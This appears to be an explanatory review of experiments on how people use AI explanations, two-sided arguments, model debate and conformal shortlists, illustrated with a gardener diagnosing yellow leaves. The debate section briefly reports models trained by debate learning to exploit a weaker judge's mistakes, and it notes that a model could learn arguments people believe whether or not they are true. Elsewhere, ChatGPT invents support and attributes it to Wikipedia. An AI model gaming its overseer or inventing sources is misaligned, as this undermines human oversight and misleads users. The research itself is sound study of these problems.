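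The comparison with search also doesn't show that using language models is bad for learning overall, because a student could learn less from a model's summaries than from searching and still learn more with the model than from ordinary lessons. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many studies and generally find that students who use language models achieve more. In one of the four, the gains were largest for knowledge and skills, and smaller and more fragile for autonomy.

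## Do arguments for and against each possibility work better than a recommendation?

When two answers conflict, the reader learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. Arguments for and against each answer could help her decide. For example, a gardener who knows the arguments for and against each possible cause of yellow leaves can check them against her own plant, whether or not the system identifies the most likely cause. Some researchers think the system should usually present the arguments without a recommendation.

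### Evidence in place of advice

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. If you suggest something else, Prudence does the same for that, but never gives you an answer. Miller argues that most AI tools for decision-making work like Bluster and should work more like Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI".

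When Miller described the two friends at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. Their preference doesn't show which friend would help them more. In the experiments that made people think before seeing an AI's advice, people performed best with the designs they liked least.

Miller also objects to contrastive explanations, which give reasons why the recommended answer is right and the others are wrong. A user who suspects one of the others is right never sees the case for it. Evaluative AI gives the evidence for and against every option, including the unlikely ones. Contrastive explanations may still teach people something, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues.

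As an example, Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back count for it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then look at another diagnosis or decide. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a working version in *Visual Evaluative AI* but tested only how accurately its models classified 140 images, so we don't know whether it helps doctors. In one version of the tool, the evidence consists of image features with names like "Feature 3", and the doctor has to work out from sample images what each one represents.

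Evaluative AI differs somewhat from an answer that offers several explanations. The skin screen offers candidates, but Prudence waits for you to propose one. This matters for dependence because a gardener who has to name a cause before she sees any evidence keeps practising that part of the diagnosis. But if she doesn't think of nitrogen, she won't see the evidence for it.

Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which supports starting with a proposed answer. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

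Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Weighing several options also takes more effort than accepting one.

### Weighing the evidence

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs a way to measure it. Le and colleagues, whose experiment on house prices compared three displays, used a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h*, it is:

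*weight of evidence* = log [ P(evidence given *h*) ÷ P(evidence given not-*h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds.

Suppose a gardener's plant has turned yellow for exactly one of three reasons, all equally common. The gardener notices that the soil is soggy and that the oldest leaves yellowed first. The table shows how often each sign would appear with each cause.

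| Sign | Overwatering | Nitrogen shortage | Root disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soggy soil | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Oldest leaves yellowed first | 20% | 80% | 20% |

If overwatering isn't the cause, one of the other two must be, and soggy soil would appear (10% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 20% of the time. Soggy soil is therefore four times as likely with overwatering as without it. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so soggy soil has a weight of +2 for overwatering. The other weights are calculated the same way.

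| Sign | Overwatering | Nitrogen shortage | Root disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soggy soil | +2.0 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Oldest leaves yellowed first | −1.3 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Total | +0.7 | −0.5 | −1.9 |

Overwatering scores highest, but the gardener can see that the case for it depends entirely on the soil. If she has just watered the plant, she can cross out the soil row. Nitrogen shortage then leads, +2.0 to −1.3. Le and colleagues include this step in their formula by multiplying each weight by how important the user thinks the evidence is. A recommendation alone would give her no reason to reconsider overwatering when she remembers that she just watered the plant.

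The totals are only approximate. Overwatering's total of +0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 44%, but a full calculation gives 53%, assuming that neither sign affects the other once we know the cause. The soggy soil makes nitrogen shortage unlikely, so the main rival is root disease, which doesn't usually yellow the oldest leaves first either. The −1.3 therefore overstates how strongly the leaves count against overwatering.

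Adding weights can also count the same evidence twice. If the gardener mentions a musty smell that comes from the same wet soil, the score for overwatering rises even though the smell adds little new evidence. Le and colleagues' model has this problem whenever clues overlap, because it treats them as independent.

### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses would sell at a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, its location and whether it had central air conditioning. The researchers chose the houses so that the model would be wrong about six of them.

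| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the evidence for and against it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Showing people evidence for all three prices reduced over-reliance by 21 percentage points compared with a recommendation. But hiding the recommendation reduced it almost as much, without any evidence about the other prices. So the fall in over-reliance doesn't indicate that people benefited from considering alternatives. They may have followed the model's wrong answers less often because nobody told them what those answers were.

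The evidence about the other prices made more difference to under-reliance. People who saw unlabelled evidence for one price often couldn't tell what it was evidence for, so they ignored it. They agreed with the model on 59% of the houses it got right and 54% of those it got wrong, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 8 points with a recommendation and 22 with evidence for all three prices. The 22-point gap is the best sign in the experiment that people were using their judgement and not just trusting the model less. All three groups finished in about 18 minutes.

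But no group did well. A person who put 50 of their 100 points on their chosen price every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than all three groups' averages. The researchers also used a model that was wrong half the time, which made scepticism unusually helpful. Compared with a recommendation, evidence for all three prices led people to reject 21% more of the model's wrong answers, but also 7% more of its right ones. Suppose those rates stayed the same with a more accurate model. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right price, showing evidence for all three would lose more right answers than it gained once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

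The experiment also had no group that saw a recommendation together with evidence for all three prices. Such a group would be the closest match to people using a language model that lists several explanations and recommends one.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices noticed when two prices had equally strong support, which a recommendation would have hidden. But for one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, although the true price was high. Showing people both sides doesn't protect them if the evidence is misleading. A model's false claim that nitrogen shortage never turns the oldest leaves yellow first could mislead a gardener in the same way.

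### A test that found no benefit

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age, their education and whether they smoked, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model, and GPT-4o put its evidence into words.

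| What people saw | Participants | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate | Average number of facts they said they used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence only if they clicked for it | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

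The last group had the version closest to Miller's proposal, because its members decided which evidence to look at. This group scored worst on average, though the differences in accuracy between the five groups weren't statistically significant. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence on both sides for all four people, which supports Miller's worry that people might ignore it.

The last column bears on dependence. When Kornowicz asked people afterwards how they had decided, those who had worked without AI named about three facts on average, while those with AI named two or fewer. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI let it do some of the thinking. They may instead have considered the facts but summed them up as "the AI's arguments". That can't fully explain the difference, because people who saw a recommendation without arguments also named fewer facts.

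Le and colleagues noticed something similar in their second experiment and saw it as a benefit. People who saw evidence for all three prices relied more on that evidence and less on their own reading of the facts about the house. This improves decisions if the evidence is sound, but it also means that people were practising reading the model's evidence rather than valuing a house.

### Why the two experiments disagree

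| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 |
| How often the model was right | 6 of 12 houses | 15 of 20 people |
| Evidence on screen from the start | Yes | Not for the group closest to Miller's proposal |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The model's accuracy could explain much of the conflict. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time. At about that accuracy, the benefit in Le and colleagues' experiment would disappear if people kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates.

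The number of possible answers probably matters too. When there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other. Kornowicz's participants could therefore have learned just as much about the rival answer from the arguments for and against a single one. With three prices, people who see evidence against "high" still have to choose between "low" and "medium", so it helps to see the evidence for each.

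Kornowicz could also have missed a real benefit. Each person made only four estimates, so scores varied much more from person to person than in Le and colleagues' experiment. A difference as small as the 0.02 or 0.03 that Le and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected. But the group that had to click for evidence did worse than the others on average, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger experiment would confirm.

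Finally, people can't learn from evidence they don't open. The group that saw the evidence automatically scored better on average than the group that had to click for it, although this could be chance. This may be a reason for a language model to include the case against an answer in its reply instead of waiting for the user to ask.

### Arguing that a claim is true and that it is false

A language model can write arguments, including wrong ones, for either side of almost any question. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether such arguments help people check facts. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool one another. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons."

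Sixteen people saw only the claims. The others also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, both of these, or a two-sided explanation. For the two-sided version, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the claim was true, then to explain why it was false, and showed people both replies side by side. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) worked from the same Wikipedia passages each time. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the right answer.

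| What people saw | One-sided explanation right | One-sided explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

Two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it got right. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations were right 78% of the time. At that rate, people would get about 76% of claims right with a one-sided explanation and 69% with a two-sided one. Two-sided explanations would lead to higher accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time.

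When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those who read two-sided explanations, and they did somewhat better when it was right, though neither difference was significant. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. Two-sided explanations therefore don't seem to replace reading the sources. With only 16 people in each group, the percentages could easily shift in a larger study.

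Judging by participants' comments, they chose the side whose argument seemed stronger in about 42% of cases. This can fail when the model invents support for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won. In the argument against it, the model correctly stated that he ranks fifth, but in the argument for it, the model repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers couldn't tell from the two arguments which rank was right, and some chose wrongly.

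In another 27% of cases, people noticed that both sides supported the same answer. Sometimes ChatGPT produced an argument that a claim was true even though the researchers had asked why it was false. For the claim about Neptune, its argument on the false side was that 14 moons contradicts "more than 13". These failures gave readers a clue about which side was weak. A newer model that argues well for either side would probably give fewer such clues, so these results may overstate how much two-sided explanations help now. On a settled question, a skilful case for the wrong side also risks creating false balance.

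### Dissent from a second model

The source of the opposing argument may matter. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotels. For each of 20 reviews, everyone saw the same prediction from a simple statistical model, which was wrong on eight of them. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw the words that supported it, highlighted in the review. A third saw the words that supported the prediction and the words that counted against it. The fourth saw the supporting words, then was told that another model disagreed and saw the words that supported that model's prediction.

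The second model's opposing argument significantly reduced over-reliance compared with a one-sided explanation. It also worked better than evidence for and against from one model, even though both displays presented both sides. This fits the idea that people become more wary when two sources disagree than when one source mentions a problem with its own answer. A language model that lists several explanations in one reply is closer to the single source.

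The researchers stress that dissent didn't significantly reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy either. With only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong prediction gets the answer right. If she rejects more wrong predictions but her score stays the same, she must also be rejecting about as many more right ones. People who saw the dissent reported less trust in the AI, and several commented that they distrusted its suggestions.

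Reingold and colleagues also chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed. These made up just 10% of their test set, so a real user would seldom see a disagreement. When she did, it would at least be a sign that the case was hard.

### Saying where the evidence conflicts

A model can show that a question is difficult by stating its confidence in one answer, but arguments for two answers also show what the doubt is about. A gardener who reads "70% sure it's overwatering" knows that there is some doubt but not what to check. She would know if the model told her that the soggy soil points to overwatering but the yellowing of the oldest leaves points to nitrogen shortage.

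*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method for explaining why a language model is uncertain about a claim. CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict with one another, then uses them to guide the model's explanation. In tests with three language models on two sets of claims, these explanations matched the models' actual uncertainty more closely than explanations from a prompt that didn't point to particular phrases. People also rated them more helpful, more informative and less repetitive.

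Those ratings don't measure whether people judged the claims more accurately. CLUE also requires access to a model's internal workings, so the user of a commercial chatbot couldn't apply it herself. She could still ask the chatbot which pieces of evidence conflict, but the reply might not reflect what made the model uncertain.

A model that reports only the conflicts it finds avoids one weakness of the two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested. ChatGPT had to argue for both answers even when all the evidence favoured one, which led it to invent things.

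### Letting people judge a debate

In a debate, two models defend rival answers and can point out each other's mistakes, whereas the arguments in a two-sided explanation don't respond to each other. A person or another model then decides which debater is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

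*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results in earlier work on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped a judge more than hearing from a single advocate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges under the same conditions.

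Much of the benefit of debate seems to depend on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when both had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the gardener, this suggests that a debate could be useful on plant disease, which the models know more about than she does, but less useful on whether her soil is wet, which only she can feel.

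Carro and colleagues ran some of the most recent experiments, with 507 people. They chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Following a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, they divided people by their prior beliefs so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

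Each person chose between two statements, such as that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or that it only supported early research. One group then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns, and chose again. Another group heard from a single copy that defended one statement, which was wrong about half the time.

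| What people read | Right before | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A debate about the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate about a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. It is less impressive than it looks, because that group started about 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing and could have gained as much by ignoring the debate and tossing a coin. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people after the debate, which is not reliably better than chance. The second row shows how well people applied what they had read to a different question on the same topic. They scored about as well as people who answered the debated question, but the gain was small enough to be luck.

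There is better evidence that debates helped people recognise when they were right. Of everyone who read a debate about their own question, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61% chose correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% did. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments were just as confident but almost always wrong, though their questions were chosen because the AI got them wrong.

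Carro and colleagues also took a majority vote among people who had read a debate, which raised accuracy from 43% to 63%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

A single advocate who defends a randomly assigned answer does not represent an ordinary assistant well, because an ordinary assistant gives the answer it considers most likely. When Carro and colleagues asked five other commercial models the same questions, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the models got 85% to 93% right without reading any debate. A person who copied one of them would have done far better than the people who weighed both sides. The case for debate is therefore strongest when people have reason to doubt that a model is honestly giving its best answer, which is the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

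Debate is still vulnerable to the judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues (2026) used debates to train models on mathematical reasoning, with a weaker model as the judge. The models became more accurate, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model trained with human judges could similarly learn to make arguments that people tend to believe, whether or not they are true.

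## Does a shortlist of candidate answers help people choose?

Le and colleagues could show evidence for every possible answer because they allowed only three prices. A plant's leaves can turn yellow for dozens of reasons, and few gardeners would read the case for each one, so a model that offers several explanations has to leave most of them out. Researchers have mainly studied how people use such shortlists in experiments with classifiers, programs that choose a label from a fixed set. Language models answering open questions have no fixed set of answers, but these experiments still show what people do with a few candidates when at least some must be wrong.

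### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lists more candidates when a model is less certain. It needs a model that gives each possible answer a probability, and some "calibration" cases whose true answers are known. Suppose a gardener has nine plants whose problems she has already identified. She asks the model about each plant, notes the probability it gave the true cause, and subtracts this from 1 to get a score. A high score means the model gave the true cause a low probability.

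| Plant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true cause | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Next she chooses a threshold. If she wants her lists to contain the true cause 90% of the time, she multiplies 0.9 by one more than the number of calibration cases and rounds up if necessary. With nine cases, 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth-smallest score, which here is the largest, 0.80.

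For each new plant, she then lists every cause with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

| Cause | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwatering | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Nitrogen shortage | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Root disease | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Spider mites | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Number of causes listed | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new plant comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest, and the list leaves out the true cause only in that case. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but if they are poor, the calibration scores will be high and the lists will be long.

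A 90% target needs at least nine cases. With eight cases, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the gardener would have to list every cause on the menu.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many plants and doesn't apply to each one separately. Suppose a tenth of the gardener's plants are ferns. If her lists contain the true cause for 95% of her other plants but only 45% of the ferns, the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes describe conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty, although the standard method isn't personalized.

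The average also covers all the sets of calibration cases she might have used, and her nine could be unrepresentative. If all nine scores fall in the lowest 80% of possible scores, her lists will omit the true cause for more than one new plant in five. The chance of this is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the guarantee holds on average for any number of them.

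The guarantee can also fail if new plants differ from the calibration cases, for example because she calibrated in summer and it is now winter. And the list can't include a cause that wasn't among the possible answers to begin with. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025), more accurate models reached the same coverage (the share of lists that contain the right answer) with shorter lists. But when a chatbot answers an open question with "three likely causes", the number three usually isn't based on any calibration.

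### Lists that vary in length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from a conformal list, a list of candidate answers that is longer when the model is less certain. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with either no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list. Each combination had 50 people. The tasks were to name everyday objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

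The last three columns show differences in people's accuracy, in standard deviations.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Accuracy of model's first choice | Three answers vs no help | Conformal list vs no help | Conformal list vs three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 83% | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 67% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 91% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

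On every task, people did better with conformal lists than with three answers. On emotions, for example, they got 59.1% right with conformal lists and 55.4% with three answers. They weren't consistently faster, perhaps because a list takes time to read.

The conformal lists helped most when they contained only one answer. This is good evidence for giving one answer when a model is confident and several when it isn't, but weaker evidence that several answers are better than one. Nobody in the experiment saw the model's first choice every time. Copying it would have got about 67% of the emotions right, more than people managed with either list. The lists didn't rank the candidates, so people couldn't tell which one the model rated most likely.

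Participants could also choose answers that weren't on the list. Those with conformal lists chose from the list 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, which was within about a percentage point of the coverage they had been told to expect. Those whose lists always had three answers chose from the list slightly more often than its coverage justified. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length may help people see when to trust a list. But people can reject the list at the right rate overall without rejecting it in the right cases. Participants also saw the correct answer after each response, so they could learn how far to trust the lists, whereas a gardener may never find out what was wrong with her plant.

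### One answer or a list?

Two other experiments directly compared lists with a single answer. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 30 people to label 18 small photos. Half saw the model's top prediction and half saw a conformal list. Both groups got 76% right, but people with lists rated the model's predictions as more useful (6.9 versus 5.4 out of 10) and trusted the model more (8.0 versus 5.9).

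The researchers included six photos for which the top prediction was wrong but the list contained the right label. This should have favoured the lists, but people with lists still scored no higher. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge lists by how much people like them, because a list that raises trust without raising accuracy may make people rely on the model more than they should.

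*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 600 people labeled 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants got either no help, the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal list. Twelve of each person's images had blur, snow, frost or similar damage, which made the model less accurate. The researchers classed an image as hard if the model had given its true label a low probability.

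| Images | Average length of conformal list | No help | One prediction | Ten predictions | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Undamaged, hard, shorter lists | 8 | | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Damaged, hard, longer lists | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

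The overall difference between one prediction and a conformal list is small, and it depends on the mix of images the researchers used. A single prediction worked best on easy damaged images, where it was always right, while conformal lists worked better on hard ones. In the fourth row, the single prediction was wrong for every image, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. In the last row, people with a list of about 91 labels did no better than people with no help.

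People often failed to choose the right answer even when the list included it. The conformal lists contained the right label for nine in ten of the hard damaged images, but people chose it only about half the time. The ten-prediction display also showed probabilities, while the conformal list only put the most likely labels first, so the two groups differed in more than list length.

Zhang and colleagues' participants could search the full menu if they didn't like the suggestions. People who saw one prediction seemed most likely to do this, with about 60% searching for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the two groups that saw lists. For undamaged images, 39% of people with one prediction never gave an answer of their own, compared with 95% of those with ten predictions and 90% of those with a conformal list.

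Part of this difference is unavoidable, because only people with a list can reject the first suggestion and try the second instead of having to look elsewhere. But the difference still supports the worry that a list can make people depend on a model to come up with possibilities.

### When people have to choose from the list

If people often make mistakes when they choose an answer that isn't on the list, a designer could restrict them to the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, with 2,751 people who made 194,407 decisions about noisy photos. One version of the system let people choose only from the list, while the other encouraged them to choose from it but allowed any label. People were more accurate when they were restricted to the list.

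For example, suppose a gardener is diagnosing 100 plants, and the shortlist contains the true cause for 95 of them. If she rejects the whole list for 15 of the 100 plants, at least ten of those rejections are mistakes, because the true cause is missing for only five. She would do better to always choose from the list, unless she was unusually good at recognising those five.

But the restriction hurts her when she knows the answer and the list omits it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a decision as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. For example, if the gardener's score rises from 75 plants to 88, the list may have corrected 15 of her answers and made her miss two she would have got right alone, but the scores show only the net gain of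 13.

Using people's decisions about the same kind of photo, Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that left out any labels caused some harm. The lists that produced the highest average accuracy caused harm in at least 1% of decisions. Making the lists longer can reduce harm, but beyond a certain point it lowers accuracy. The harm estimates assume that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one that contained it. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the same person would have done with a different list.

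These results don't apply directly to chatbots, because users can reject every candidate a chatbot offers. But nine in ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants with conformal lists chose from them for undamaged images, although they were free to answer otherwise. If the right answer isn't on the list, someone who never looks further will miss it whether the list is optional or compulsory.

Later work aims to have the AI add answers the person missed without removing right ones she had thought of. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the AI build the list together, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the idea to several rounds. The gardener could write down overwatering and spider mites, and the model could add nitrogen shortage.

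Narrowing people's options can sometimes produce better results than either the person or the AI achieves alone. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they tried to contain a wildfire. When an AI limited which actions they could take at each step, they did about 30% better than people who played without it, and over 2% better than the AI playing by itself. The gain over the AI is small, but it suggests that people contributed something. By contrast, in many of the experiments on explanations and arguments, people would have done at least as well by copying the AI.

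### A list does not rank its own candidates

Hullman and colleagues object that a conformal set doesn't indicate which candidates are more credible, so people have no clear rule for choosing among them. Suppose that before consulting a model, the gardener gives overwatering a probability of 1/2, nitrogen shortage 1/3 and root disease 1/6. The model then lists only nitrogen shortage and root disease, with 95% coverage. She could respond in at least two ways.

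| How she uses the list | Overwatering | Nitrogen shortage | Root disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her own odds between the two listed causes | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| She treats the two listed causes as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first response seems more sensible, but it assumes that the 95% applies to this list. To update her beliefs properly, she would need to know how often each cause was right when the model gave this list, and few users will have that record.

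A third option is to prepare for the worst. If root disease could kill the plant and a nitrogen shortage would only slow its growth, she might check the roots first, whichever cause is more likely. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a person who wants to limit her worst losses, and knows only the set of candidates, should choose the action whose worst outcome across that set is least bad. She can make this comparison with a list, but not with a single answer.

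If the gardener had no information that the model lacked, accurate probabilities would be enough for her to choose from the list. But if the model lacks the fact that she moved the plant last week, its probabilities may be wrong for her plant. Removing the probabilities wouldn't help, because the missing fact could also have affected which causes the model listed. She needs a way to combine what she knows with the model's evidence, such as the reasons for and against each candidate.

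Hullman and colleagues also argue that accuracy is an incomplete measure of good decisions. Suppose a doctor thinks a skin condition has an 80% chance of being psoriasis and a 20% chance of being melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Psoriasis is the most likely label, but she should probably still test for melanoma. "80% psoriasis" is therefore a poor answer, because it leaves out what the other 20% is. An experiment that counts only correct labels would not measure this benefit of a list.

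### Lists of possible diagnoses

Lists of explanations are probably most familiar in medicine. Doctors often work from a "differential diagnosis", a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and shorten it with examinations and tests. A wrong candidate does less damage here than in an image-labelling task because the doctor doesn't have to choose straight away. According to Hullman and colleagues, clinicians in a 2022 interview study by Lu and colleagues described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

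A good list doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis, however. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tests models that classify cancers. When a model's first choice was wrong, its conformal list still contained the right label 79.7% of the time. In one example, the list showed that a breast tumour's HER2 status (a protein measurement that affects treatment) was uncertain, which would be a reason to order another test. But no doctor used the lists to make a decision, so the results don't show whether they improve diagnosis. The 79.7% figure also depends on how many of the possible labels each list includes. With four possible labels, a list of three will include the right one two-thirds of the time when the first choice is wrong, even if the model picks the other two at random.

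There is some evidence that lists help clinicians in practice. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Jain and colleagues tested a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photos and a patient's history. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. The tool was an image classifier, not a language model.

McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, tested lists from a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from published case reports. They first listed diagnoses without help, then revised the list using either search engines and standard medical resources, or those resources plus the model. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten on the final list.

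| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with search and standard resources | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with those resources and the model | 51.7% |
| The model alone | 59.1% |

The model helped clinicians write better lists, but their lists were still worse than the model's own. In some cases, clinicians must have left out a correct diagnosis that the model could have supplied. Zhang and colleagues' participants similarly overlooked the right label on a long list, although they were choosing a single answer, while the clinicians were deciding what to include.

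The study doesn't show whether patients would have received better diagnoses, because the clinicians' final answers were lists. A clinician could list the right condition ninth and never test for it. The cases were also unusually hard, and the clinicians couldn't examine patients or order tests. Since they wrote their own lists before seeing the model's, the results may not apply to a doctor who asks the model first.

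### How long should the list be?

The best length for a shortlist depends on how well the user can recognise the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An expert always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, while a guesser picks from the list at random. The coverage figures in this table are invented to illustrate how the two users' needs conflict.

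| Number of causes listed | List contains the true cause | Expert is right | Guesser is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 19% |

Real people fall somewhere in between. A botanist might gain from five candidates that would only confuse a beginner.

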